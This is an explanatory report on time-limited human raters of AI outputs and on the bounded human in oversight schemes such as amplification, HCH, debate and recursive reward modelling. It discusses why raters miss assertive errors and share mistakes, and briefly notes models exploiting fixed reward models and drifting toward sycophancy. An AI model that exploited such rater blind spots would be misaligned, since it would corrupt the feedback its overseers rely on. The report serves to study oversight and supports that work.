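# Time-limited human raters of AI outputs, and what they show about the bounded human in oversight proposals

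## The limited human in oversight proposals and in today's rating work

Companies that develop AI models pay people, called raters, labelers or annotators, to judge what the models produce. A rater might compare two answers to the same question and record which is better, score a single answer, or mark the sentences that contain mistakes. Developers use these judgements to train and evaluate models. Raters have a limited number of minutes for each item, and they can draw only on what they already know, what is on the screen and what they can look up.

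Since 2016, AI safety researchers have also proposed ways to supervise AI systems whose work no single person could evaluate unaided. Several of these proposals include a bounded human unit, a person with much the same limits as today's raters, who sees a small piece of a problem for a short time and answers one question about it. How well the scheme works depends partly on how well this person judges, and today's raters are the largest group already doing something like that job.

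One example will serve throughout. A rater has 15 minutes and two answers of 500 words each to a homeowner's question: should she replace her gas boiler with a heat pump? Answer A recommends the pump and calculates that it will pay for itself in nine years. Answer B advises her to wait, and puts the figure at sixteen. At 250 words a minute, reading both takes four minutes. Eleven remain for finding out who is right, which means looking up energy prices, redoing the arithmetic and checking whether the subsidy in answer A exists. (The 15 minutes is an illustration; the section on time per item gives reported limits.)

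### How a rating becomes a training signal

The main route from a rating to a change in a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has four steps.

1. The developer takes a prompt, here the heat-pump question, and samples two or more answers from the model.
2. A rater judges them. The record of that judgement is a preference label. If several raters judge the same answers, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority vote.
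3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on a large set of preference labels, so that it can predict from the text of an answer how raters would judge it.
4. The developer trains the original model by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

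The reward model usually gives each answer a number r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is modeled as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50% when the numbers are equal and about 88% when A's is two points higher. Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

That formula fits the reward model to what raters recorded and includes nothing about heat pumps, so if hurried raters tend to favour the answer with the more confident payback figure, confident payback figures will earn a higher score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, count it as an advantage of the method that the user need not give feedback on every interaction, since reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than anyone could judge. But this also means that the eleven minutes a rater spends, checking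 or not, help to set the scores of many answers that no human will read. Leike and colleagues propose collecting ratings throughout training, because a model can learn to exploit a fixed reward model.

Some methods don't use all four steps. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points to Direct Preference Optimization, which drops the separate reward model but still uses human labels, so the rater's job is the same.

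### What human raters still do

Human ratings are no longer the only source of reward, and in some fields they are not the main one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three sources, of which human feedback is the oldest. For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards, where a program compares the final answer with a known solution or applies another mechanical test. For open-ended questions, they increasingly write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model judge the answer on each criterion and combine the results into one number.

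The heat-pump question has no answer key, so answers to it can't be tested mechanically. That leaves a rubric or a preference, which *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes as the two dominant forms of supervision where nobody can verify the answer automatically. With a rubric, the human writes the criteria instead of grading each answer. Someone who knows about heating might write the criterion "states the electricity price it assumes", and an AI grader would then apply it to thousands of answers. Machines now write some rubrics too. According to *JudgmentBench*, much of the work on rubrics assumes that those generated from a reference answer are about as informative as those written by experts.

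People still directly compare answers where taste and judgement matter. *Lecture 8* of the course on Nathan Lambert's RLHF textbook describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", and gives the examples of which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. In the heat-pump answers, clarity and tone are matters of preference, but the payback period is a fact, or at least an estimate that can be badly wrong, and one label has to cover all of it.

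It is hard to establish how much of the rating still comes from people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning models with human goals, while Manning's description of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation. These claims are compatible, since a developer can keep the preference step but buy fewer of the preferences from humans. Public evidence can't settle the proportions because, according to the textbook, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. The largest recent public datasets are from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Many newer teams skip human data and use AI feedback or an existing reward model. The publicly visible rating work is therefore only a sample of what large developers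 commission, and probably not a representative one.

### Four designs with a limited human inside

The oversight proposals start from a problem that rating work already has in a mild form. A rater who can just about check a payback calculation in eleven minutes could not check a new drug design or the security of a large network, and more time would help only to a point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, concludes that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability between an AI and its human overseers widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, the plan therefore uses AI for part of the oversight rather than relying purely on humans. The older designs differ in where they place the human.

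**Iterated amplification** makes the human a coordinator. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested a version in which a human H answers a question with help from the current model X. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H answers the original question. A second model learns to imitate H, so that the procedure can run without calling on H each time, and X trains on the resulting answers. X becomes slightly better, so H and X together do too, and the cycle repeats. The human may see only small parts of the material. With a hundred-page design document, H would look up a few passages and leave the rest to subquestions. The heat-pump rater in this position would ask what electricity price answer A assumes, whether that price is current, and whether the sum follows from it, and then combine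 the replies rather than weigh up 1,000 words herself.

Christiano and colleagues tested their training method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, using a hand-written procedure in place of the human. The procedure made between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions per puzzle, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The result is encouraging for the training method, but Christiano and colleagues add that it doesn't show whether humans can break interesting real-world tasks into parts.

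**HCH**, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Paul Christiano's idealised version of the same idea. A person has a machine that answers each question exactly as that person would if they had such a machine. The person is therefore consulting a copy of themselves. Each copy gets an ordinary question and may pass parts of it to further copies, and so on without end. The definition sets no time limit, so anyone who wants to reason about HCH in practice has to add one.

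The 15-minute limit used here comes from *Factored Cognition*, a project of Ought, a research organisation that set out to test whether thinking can be divided up in this way. In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. The person is then given 100 equally capable assistants, who also have 15 minutes each and return their answers immediately. Together, the assistants add 25 hours of work. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, the total passes 2,500 hours, though no one has worked for more than 15 minutes or needs to know the big picture. Ought wanted small pieces because machine learning needs examples to imitate, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get examples of deliberation was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts.

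**Debate** makes the human a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The human reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The agents are trained to win. If the question or the answers are too long for the human to read, the agents reveal only the parts they want to argue about. In the example, the agent behind answer B might say that answer A counts a subsidy that expired last year. The agent behind A can contest that or lose, so the judge spends the 15 minutes on that claim.

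The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. Their main experiment involved no humans. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

**Recursive reward modelling**, proposed by Leike and colleagues, stays closest to present practice because it keeps the RLHF loop and adds a helper for the rater. A first agent trains on ordinary human feedback on a fairly easy task. It then helps the human evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Since no one wants to read a whole novel to produce a single reward, assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace the development of the characters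 and assess the prose, and the human judges the novel using their reports. The human's share of the evaluation shrinks with every round. Someone must also divide up the evaluation so that it covers every aspect of the task, since nothing constrains the next agent on an aspect that no one assesses. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes of one round grow in the next.

### Checking more than one can produce

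All four designs depend on people being able to check things they could not have produced. Leike and colleagues state this explicitly as an assumption that holds for many tasks, though not all. It fails for a bare yes or no. If the homeowner's adviser just says "yes, buy it", checking that answer takes as much work as answering the question. Five hundred words of reasoning would give the checker steps to examine.

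Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, make the asymmetry more exact with a comparison borrowed from Irving and colleagues. It comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The human is a procedure H with fixed ability that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The models have unlimited ability. Which questions H and the models can settle together then depends on the job H is given.

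If H has to supply the answers for a model to imitate, the pair can handle only what H can compute, written H(q) for a question q. This is the class P. If H only has to check an answer x that the model has found, the formula is ∃x H(q,x), meaning that some x passes H's check. This is the class NP, which appears to be much larger. A standard example is finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once, which can take exponentially long with known methods, although checking a proposed trip is quick. Saunders and colleagues place RLHF at the NP level. The rater with two answers on the heat pump is a checker in this sense, and she has to find the flaws herself.

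One level up, a second model searches for flaws instead of H. It writes a critique y that points out a specific flaw, and H decides only whether the critique holds. The formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q,x,y), which means there is an answer x for which H would judge no critique valid. Two-step debate and two-step recursive reward modelling are both at this level. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

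Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a weak judge can settle a dispute over a long calculation. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below about a billion and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After about 30 rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge, who until then has only added and subtracted, tests whether that number is prime.

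The human's ability is the same at every level, and only the task changes. A change of task doesn't always move the human up a level. For example, the table in Saunders and colleagues' paper puts direct editing of the answer back at the lowest level, because editing is a way of producing. In principle, then, a developer could get more out of the same rater in the same 15 minutes by assigning a different task.

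Irving and colleagues call these arguments only analogies, which leaves open how much of this applies to people. A polynomial-time procedure gets more time as the question gets longer, whereas the rater's 15 minutes are fixed. Debate deals with this by showing the judge small excerpts, but Irving and colleagues concede that a judge who follows only a few statements at a time may be weaker or more prone to error. They also worry about belief bias, the habit of accepting an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Their theory implies that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but it does not establish where the threshold is or whether humans are above it. They regard that as a question for experiment.

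### Four variables

Four things therefore define the unit: the time the human has, the information they can see, the question they are asked, and the help available to them.

| | Time | Information in view | Question asked | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF rater | An allowance that varies by project | Usually the full text of the answers | Which answer is better? | Often a web search; sometimes an AI assistant |
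| Human in amplification or HCH | 15 minutes in Ought's version | The question and small parts of the material | Which subquestions help, and what follows from the replies? | Copies of the current model, or of the human |
| Judge in a debate | Long enough to read a limited number of short statements | The exchange and the excerpts the agents reveal | Which agent said the most useful true thing? | Each agent's objections to the other |
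| Human in recursive reward modelling | A small share of the whole evaluation | The output, largely by way of reports on it | How good is this output? | Agents from earlier rounds |

The effect of a time limit depends on the task and on what help the rater has. Fifteen minutes is tight for comparing two full answers but generous for deciding whether a subsidy has expired. A report that raters miss many errors in 15 minutes is hard to interpret without knowing whether they had to find the errors themselves or were given a critique.

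In the proposals, someone chose these settings as part of an argument. Ought set its 15-minute limit to raise the question of how far many short contributions can go. In rating work, the limits came from practical needs, so raters are bounded human units de facto rather than by design. A developer that wants 100,000 comparisons at 15 minutes each has to pay for 25,000 hours of work. At an hour each, it has to pay for 100,000 hours, and the labels may arrive after the model has changed. The time per item therefore depends on budget and schedule, not on how long a careful person needs to fully check a payback calculation. Raters are asked "which is better?" for similar reasons, since the question is quick to answer and produces the kind of data needed to train the reward model.

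Cost also plays a part in the proposals. A million answers that took 15 minutes each are far easier to collect than a million that took a year each, and debate would hand most of the judging to a reward model because, as Irving and colleagues put it, "Human time is expensive". But the limits in commercial rating shift with the budget and the project, and nobody based them on a theory of how people deliberate well under constraint. There is usually no comparison group that rates the same items with more time.

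## What makes a label good: accuracy, agreement and shared error

Developers can measure the quality of preference labels in three ways. Agreement is how often two raters give the same item the same label. Accuracy is how often a label matches the gold label, the answer that researchers treat as correct, which might come from a full test suite or from experts working without a time limit. Usefulness for training is how much a model improves after training on the labels. Agreement is the easiest to measure because it takes only a second rater, and nobody has to know the right answer.

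Agreement can be high when accuracy is low. Suppose three raters check four claims from answer A, the one that told the homeowner to buy the heat pump (an invented example):

| Claim in answer A | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pump runs on electricity | Accept | Accept | Accept | Correct |
| Installing the pump costs more than replacing the boiler | Accept | Reject | Accept | Correct |
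| A subsidy covers part of the price | Accept | Accept | Accept | Wrong: it expired last year |
| The pump pays for itself in nine years | Accept | Accept | Accept | Wrong: the sum includes the subsidy |

Comparing the raters two at a time on each claim gives 12 pairs of labels, of which 10 (83%) match. Yet the majority is right about only two of the four claims. All three raters accepted the subsidy because it sounded plausible, and none of them looked it up. That mistake also led the majority to get the payback period wrong.

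The last two rows contain six false positives, in which a rater accepted a wrong output as correct. Rater 2's rejection of the installation cost is a false negative, because the claim was correct. An accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors, but a false positive rewards the model for a mistake, while a false negative withholds a reward it had earned. The withheld reward matters less if other raters accept similar claims.

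For training, it also matters whether errors are random or shared. A random error is a slip that the next rater would probably not repeat, while a shared error is one that many raters make on the same item. Suppose answer B is better, and three quarters of raters prefer it while the rest slip at random. Using the formula given earlier, the reward model will score B about 1.1 points above A. The slips have narrowed the gap, but the order is right, and further labels on similar pairs will confirm it. Now suppose three quarters of raters prefer A because they trust its confidently stated payback figure. The reward model will score A about 1.1 points above B, and more labels will reinforce the wrong order.

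Accurate labels can also be of little use. Raters would be right to reject a page of gibberish, but that label doesn't help train a model that never writes gibberish. The direct test of usefulness is to train a model on the labels and measure its performance. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did this with Chinese preference data. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.62 on a benchmark after training on GPT-4's preferences, and 6.29 after training on human rankings. But the GPT-4 set was about fifteen times larger. The benchmark's graders were also AI models, so some of the gain may only reflect preferences they share with GPT-4.

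### How often raters agree

Jin and colleagues report that human raters in earlier RLHF work commonly agreed on 60% to 75% of comparisons. Their own three raters, all PhD students, compared 300 pairs of answers, choosing A, B or a tie for each. Any two of them agreed on between 77% and 80% of the pairs.

Agreement was lower in *SocialArena* (2026), a more recent dataset for evaluating the social intelligence of language models. Three raters chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of items, two of the three agreed on 53%, and each chose a different label on 8%. An average pair of raters therefore agreed on about 57% of items, compared with 25% under uniform guessing. *SocialArena* treats this as a high level of consistency because unanimity was six times as common as under guessing, but guessing is a weak baseline for raters who are supposed to have read the answers.

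These figures don't establish a trend in either direction. Four options leave more room to disagree than three, and three PhD students with interests in the same field may share more assumptions than a mixed group. Agreement also depends on how far apart the two answers are.

Where a right answer exists, an agreement rate puts an upper limit on accuracy. Whenever two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on 80% of items, at least 10% of their labels are wrong, so their average accuracy can't be above 90%. At 60% agreement, it can't be above 80%. But no agreement rate guarantees a minimum accuracy, since raters who agree on everything could be wrong about everything.

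Some disagreement isn't error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes RLHF as usually assuming a stable preference and treating departures from it as noise. It suggests that labels may instead shift with the rater's state. Raters are not very consistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, and counted score differences of 15 points or more as conflicts. The median rater had conflicts on more than half of the pairs. A few of these conflicts may be reasonable, since the prompts weren't identical, but it seems unlikely that most are.

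AI judges usually agree with each other more than people do. Jin and colleagues compared six AI models with their human raters. The models agreed with each other on roughly 90% to 96% of pairs, and also agreed fairly well with the humans, so Jin and colleagues concluded that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) gives a reason for caution. A non-expert and a professional annotation team each labelled 90 items from paper abstracts. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two frontier AI models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other but only 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional team. The humans agreed too little with each other to provide a reliable reference for checking whether the models were right or shared a mistake.

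### What a majority vote should achieve

For independent raters, the benefit of a majority vote is easy to calculate. If n raters (an odd number) judge an item, and each is right with probability p regardless of what the others do, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick those k raters out of n. For five raters with an individual accuracy of 75.1%, there are three ways to get a correct majority:

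- All five are right: 0.751^5 = 23.9%.
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.751^4 × 0.249 = 39.6%.
- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.751^3 × 0.249^2 = 26.3%.

The total is 89.8%. Three raters would reach 84.5% and seven would reach 93.0%, so a developer who trusted the formula would expect to reach almost any accuracy by hiring more raters.

The 75.1% figure comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind fact-checking study in which raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. It is the rate at which single raters matched the gold label. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority vote matched the gold label only 80.6% of the time, about nine points below the accuracy calculated for five independent raters.

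The treatment of ties may explain part of this gap. An even number of raters can tie, and Jain and colleagues marked every tie as "Inaccurate". Six independent raters with this accuracy would tie on about 13% of sentences. Compared with tossing a coin, the rule lowers the score only if more of the tied sentences are true than false. In the extreme case, where every sentence is true and half of them have six ratings, it lowers the score by about three points, or about five if that half have four ratings each. Four to six points of the gap would still remain.

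Most of the remainder probably comes from the formula's two assumptions, that all items are equally hard and that raters err independently. The table shows three hypothetical sets of items on which a single rater is right 75% of the time.

| Set of items | One rater | Five raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are right 75% of the time on every item | 75% | 90% | almost 100% |
| Half the items at 95%, half at 55% | 75% | 80% | 92% |
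| Four fifths of the items at 90%, one fifth at 15% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

In the second set, the items differ in difficulty. On the hard half, each rater does only slightly better than chance, so using five raters hardly helps, but the majority of a large enough group will still be right. In the third set, raters share errors. On one item in five, 85% of raters make the same mistake, so the majority is nearly always wrong, and adding raters makes a wrong majority even more likely.

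With five raters, the second and third sets give the same result, which is close to the 80.6% that Jain and colleagues observed, so their averages can't show how much of the gap comes from uneven difficulty and how much from shared error. Separating the two would take many more ratings per sentence or a breakdown of how the votes split on each one.

Another result suggests that the pattern of errors depends on what raters see. Jain and colleagues showed raters search results and quotations from websites for the sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about. Single raters again scored 75.1%, but this time the majority vote reached 84.5%. The comparison isn't clean, because the sentences were different and some raters had had practice, but voting still helped the two groups by quite different amounts.

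The gold label in this study was itself the majority vote of three raters with special training in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate, but that doesn't rule out shared error among the trained raters. If a plausible but mistaken web page misled two of the three, an ordinary rater who got the sentence right would be counted as wrong.

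### Where shared errors come from

Raters with little time look for cues that are quicker to judge than the truth, and if they all use the same cue they will make the same mistakes. The best-known experiment on this is now three years old. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, in simple or in complex language. Raters recruited online then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals to answer, the two groups reported these rates of factual error:

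| Style of answer | Raters' figure | Researchers' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found more errors in the more assertive answers, but the raters found fewer. Even if every error the raters marked was real, they missed about nine in ten of the faulty assertive answers, four in five of the faulty answers given with no special instruction, and somewhat over two in five of the faulty cautious ones. Plain accuracy would largely hide these false positives, because a rater who accepted every answer in the second row without reading it would have been right about 80% of the time.

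Complex language did not have the same effect. The raters' figure barely changed, and the gap between the two groups was wider for simple answers. Hosking and colleagues had expected difficult words to make a text more believable, but their data on factual errors don't support that.

The sample was only 300 answers across the five styles, so differences of a few points mean little. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. But a gap of 22 points is hard to put down to either problem. Voting is also unlikely to have closed the gap, because the raters' figures probably include its benefit already. The first experiment combined four ratings per answer by taking the most common one, and the second, which produced the table, used a similar procedure. The raters' level of agreement didn't reveal a problem either.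 In the first experiment, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, which Hosking and colleagues call good.

The same paper gives evidence of other cues. Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though it isn't clear which caused which. Raters preferred longer answers, up to the point where the text began to repeat itself. When an answer appeared under the wrong prompt, raters marked down its facts as well as its relevance, although the facts had not changed. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression that affects every later judgement. They also cite work from the same year by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that training on preferences can sacrifice truth for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they already believe. A rater's own beliefs are therefore a cue too, and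 if most raters hold the same mistaken belief, their labels will share the error.

The percentages date from 2023, and the models in the experiment, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are far behind current ones, whose mistakes on such tasks are presumably rarer and harder to spot. The concern remains, however. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists among the common errors in preference data that longer answers look more helpful and that raters prefer fluent wrong answers. It recommends fact-checking and expert labels to counter the second error. It does not measure either error again, so how often raters miss a confident error in a 2026 model's answer is still an open question.

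Shared instructions can also produce shared errors. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated people labelling objects in images and found that measured consensus rose when more of them followed the same labelling convention. Developers write guidelines partly to raise agreement in this way. If the guidelines tell raters to accept any figure that comes with a source, agreement on the heat-pump answers will rise whether or not the sources are reliable.

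### How many raters are enough

Researchers have commonly used between one and five raters per item when they evaluate models. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to test whether that is enough. It starts from real datasets in which several people labelled each item, mostly for subjective qualities such as whether a comment is toxic. For each simulated item, it draws a probability for every possible label, following the pattern in the real data. It uses those probabilities to generate labels for the human raters and for a model A, and adds some noise to generate labels for a model B, so model A is better by construction. The simulation is repeated 1,000 times for each combination of number of items and number of raters per item, to see how many ratings a statistical test needs to detect the difference reliably.

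In their summary of the results, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) say that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Around 1,000 ratings in total can still be enough if the developer divides them well. That total could mean one rating each for 1,000 items or 20 ratings each for 50 items. More items help more than extra raters if the aim is only to see whether a model matches the majority label, but capturing the spread of opinion requires the extra raters.

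This simulation treated each rating as coming from a new person, whereas real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption by resampling real raters along with the items they had labelled. In one dataset, the same raters had worked through batches of 20 social media comments. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to tell the two models apart by majority label from 500 to 2,500. Collecting one rating per comment still required the fewest ratings in total for that purpose. On a measure that uses the whole spread of labels, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20.

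The benefit of adding raters also diminishes at different points for different work. In the image-labelling simulations of *KαLOS*, consensus rose steeply with the first few raters and flattened beyond about six to eight. Three raters per item are probably too few to describe how opinion divides, but may be more than a developer needs if only the majority label matters.

None of these simulations tests whether the raters are right. In the Google work, "gold" means the raters' answers, and model A counts as better because its labels follow the same pattern as theirs. That definition is sensible for toxicity, where the researchers mainly want to know the raters' opinion. For a payback period, it would build any error the raters share into the standard. Adding raters reduces random error and gives a better picture of real differences in taste, but fifty people who all think an expired subsidy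 still applies will produce a stable but wrong label. Correcting it requires at least some raters to have time to look up the subsidy, and to do so.

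## Time per item: what raters get, what they use and what it buys

Published figures for a rater's time per item can mean three different things. Time allowed is the limit that a deadline or timer sets, time paid for is the part that earns the rater money, and time used is how long the rater spends on the item. A rater might have 15 minutes on the timer, earn a flat fee that assumes 10, and submit after 6. News reports mostly give time allowed and research papers mostly give time used, so a three-minute deadline in a news report doesn't contradict a seven-minute average in a paper.

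### Deadlines and pay

Most public information about commercial deadlines comes from journalists who have spoken to contractors, mainly raters of Google's chatbots. The shortest limit they report is 60 seconds. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarises a Business Insider report by Thomas Maxwell, in which raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better of two chatbot answers to a prompt. Some said they ended up guessing, especially on technical subjects. One called the problem "Three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

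Internal documents support some of these complaints. In a Bloomberg investigation, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) found deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The answers covered subjects from medication doses to state laws. Pay could be as low as $14 an hour, or 70 cents for three minutes.

The guidelines that Alba saw told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines treated as a minor mistake. Google told Bloomberg that some of the workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, that ratings don't directly affect what its models produce, and that it has other ways of improving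 accuracy. Three minutes may be enough to judge tone, but it is very little time to make sure that an answer contains no inaccurate information, which the guidelines also told raters to do.

In 2025 the Guardian reported that a timer for Google's raters had dropped from 30 minutes to 15. The 60 seconds in the earlier report came from a different project, so the two figures don't show that deadlines have become more generous. Journalists also tend to report the shortest deadline they hear of, and none of these reports gives an average.

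How the time limit is enforced also matters. Ed Stackhouse, who rated for Google through the contractor Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said its suppliers set the working conditions.

Pay can put pressure on a rater even where the deadline is soft. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes the rules at Outlier, a rating platform owned by the data company Scale AI. An on-screen timer records the work, and a worker who runs out of time can abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate. Some projects have a second limit, after which the worker earns nothing for the task. One worker had to correct two problems in a document within the time limit. She fixed one but could not find the other, and faced losing the whole payment after two hours of work.

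Under rules like these, the last minutes of checking pay the least and can cost the rater everything earned so far. Taking extra time is therefore most expensive on the items that most need it. If the heat-pump rater begins to suspect with one minute left that the subsidy has expired, it is in her financial interest to submit the label she has.

Many platforms also don't pay for time spent learning the job. John, a British worker whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed, spent 36 hours on paid tasks over three months and another 12 on unpaid training. His $15 an hour comes to $11.25 across all 48 hours, or less if any tasks paid a lower rate. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who averaged 22.7 hours a week on their platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. Raters who aren't paid to study the guidelines have a reason to skim them, but neither source measures the effect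 on labels.

### Time that raters use

Researchers who log their raters' work give firmer numbers, though only for small projects. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional annotators read short conversations with a chatbot and compared two possible replies, choosing either one or "neutral". They took an average of 56 seconds (median 48) to judge which reply was less harmful and 57 seconds (median 47) to judge which was more helpful. The annotators worked on their own laptops and could stop after any batch of ten, so they apparently set their own pace.

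These averages may be slightly low because He and colleagues removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds to exclude breaks. That could also remove time a rater spent checking a fact in another browser window. Even so, a rater reading 250 words a minute gets through about 240 words in 57 seconds, which probably leaves little time for anything except reading the conversation and the replies.

Raters take much longer on harder material. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a restaurant review, news article, Wikipedia page or AI research paper. This took them 419 seconds on average (about seven minutes), or 455 seconds when they also marked the good and bad passages. These averages exclude unusually long and short times, to reduce the effect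 of breaks.

A person can read about 1,750 words in seven minutes. The annotators highlighted around 415 words per answer, so a pair of answers ran to at least 830 words unless the highlights overlapped. Reading both answers left less than four minutes for the question, the source document and the decision. That is too little time to read a research paper, so the annotators must have skimmed or searched the longer documents unless they already knew them from earlier items. On the 100 items that all of them judged, they agreed only moderately on which answer was better, with agreement of 0.47 on a scale that corrects for chance.

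Finding and writing up flaws takes even longer. People took about six minutes to critique a summary in a study by Saunders and colleagues, and about 50 minutes to review a piece of code in OpenAI's research on CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code.

| Task | Source | Kind of time | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two chatbot answers | Search Engine Land, summarising Business Insider | Allowed | 60 seconds to several minutes |
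| Auditing a chatbot answer | Alba | Allowed | As little as 3 minutes |
| Rating AI answers for Google | The Guardian, 2025 | Allowed | 15 minutes, down from 30 |
| Tasks on Outlier | AlgorithmWatch | Paid for | Full rate for the allotted time, then a reduced rate, then nothing on some projects |
| Comparing two replies in a short conversation | He and colleagues | Used | 57 seconds |
| Comparing two long answers about a document | CH-Wang and colleagues | Used | 7 minutes |
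| Critiquing a summary | Saunders and colleagues | Used | About 6 minutes |
| Reviewing code | OpenAI's CriticGPT research | Used | About 50 minutes |

The times used differ by a factor of about 50. Even the two plain comparisons differ by a factor of seven, although the raters were nominally doing the same job. There is therefore no typical time for a preference label without knowing how long and difficult the answers were. The time people used also doesn't show how much they needed. An annotator who stops after 57 seconds may have seen everything that matters or may have given up too early.

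### What fits into fifteen minutes

In the heat-pump example, reading the two answers takes four of the 15 minutes. Suppose the answers together contain ten claims worth checking: the prices of the pump, its installation and a new boiler, the subsidy, the prices of gas and electricity, the efficiency of the pump, the heat the house needs in a year, and the two payback calculations. The remaining 11 minutes allow an average of 66 seconds per claim. In that time, a rater may notice that an electricity price looks odd, but is unlikely to find the current rules for a subsidy, read the conditions and work out whether this homeowner qualifies.

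If a proper check takes three minutes, the rater can check three claims and have two minutes left to decide. She has to label the answers without checking the other seven claims. Checking all ten would take 34 minutes including the reading, so even the old 30-minute timer would be too short. With three minutes in total, she would read only 750 of the 1,000 words. With 60 seconds, she would read only half of answer A.

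A sensible rater will prioritize the points on which the answers disagree, because those decide which one is better. If both assume the same electricity price, checking it probably won't change her preference, whereas a subsidy that appears only in answer A could explain much of the gap between nine years and sixteen. This approach works well for choosing between two answers but poorly for finding out whether either is right, because she isn't looking for mistakes that both contain. Training on her preference then teaches the reward model to treat the better answer as good, including its mistake.

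### A simple model of search

Research on industrial inspection offers a way to reason about how much extra time should help. Colin Drury's work in the 1970s on people inspecting sheet materials for faults separates two steps: the inspector has to come across the fault, and then has to recognise it as one. If inspectors search at random, the chance that they have come across a given fault rises quickly at first and then levels off. For a rater looking for a flaw in an answer, a simple version is

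P(found by t) = c(1 − e^(−λt)).

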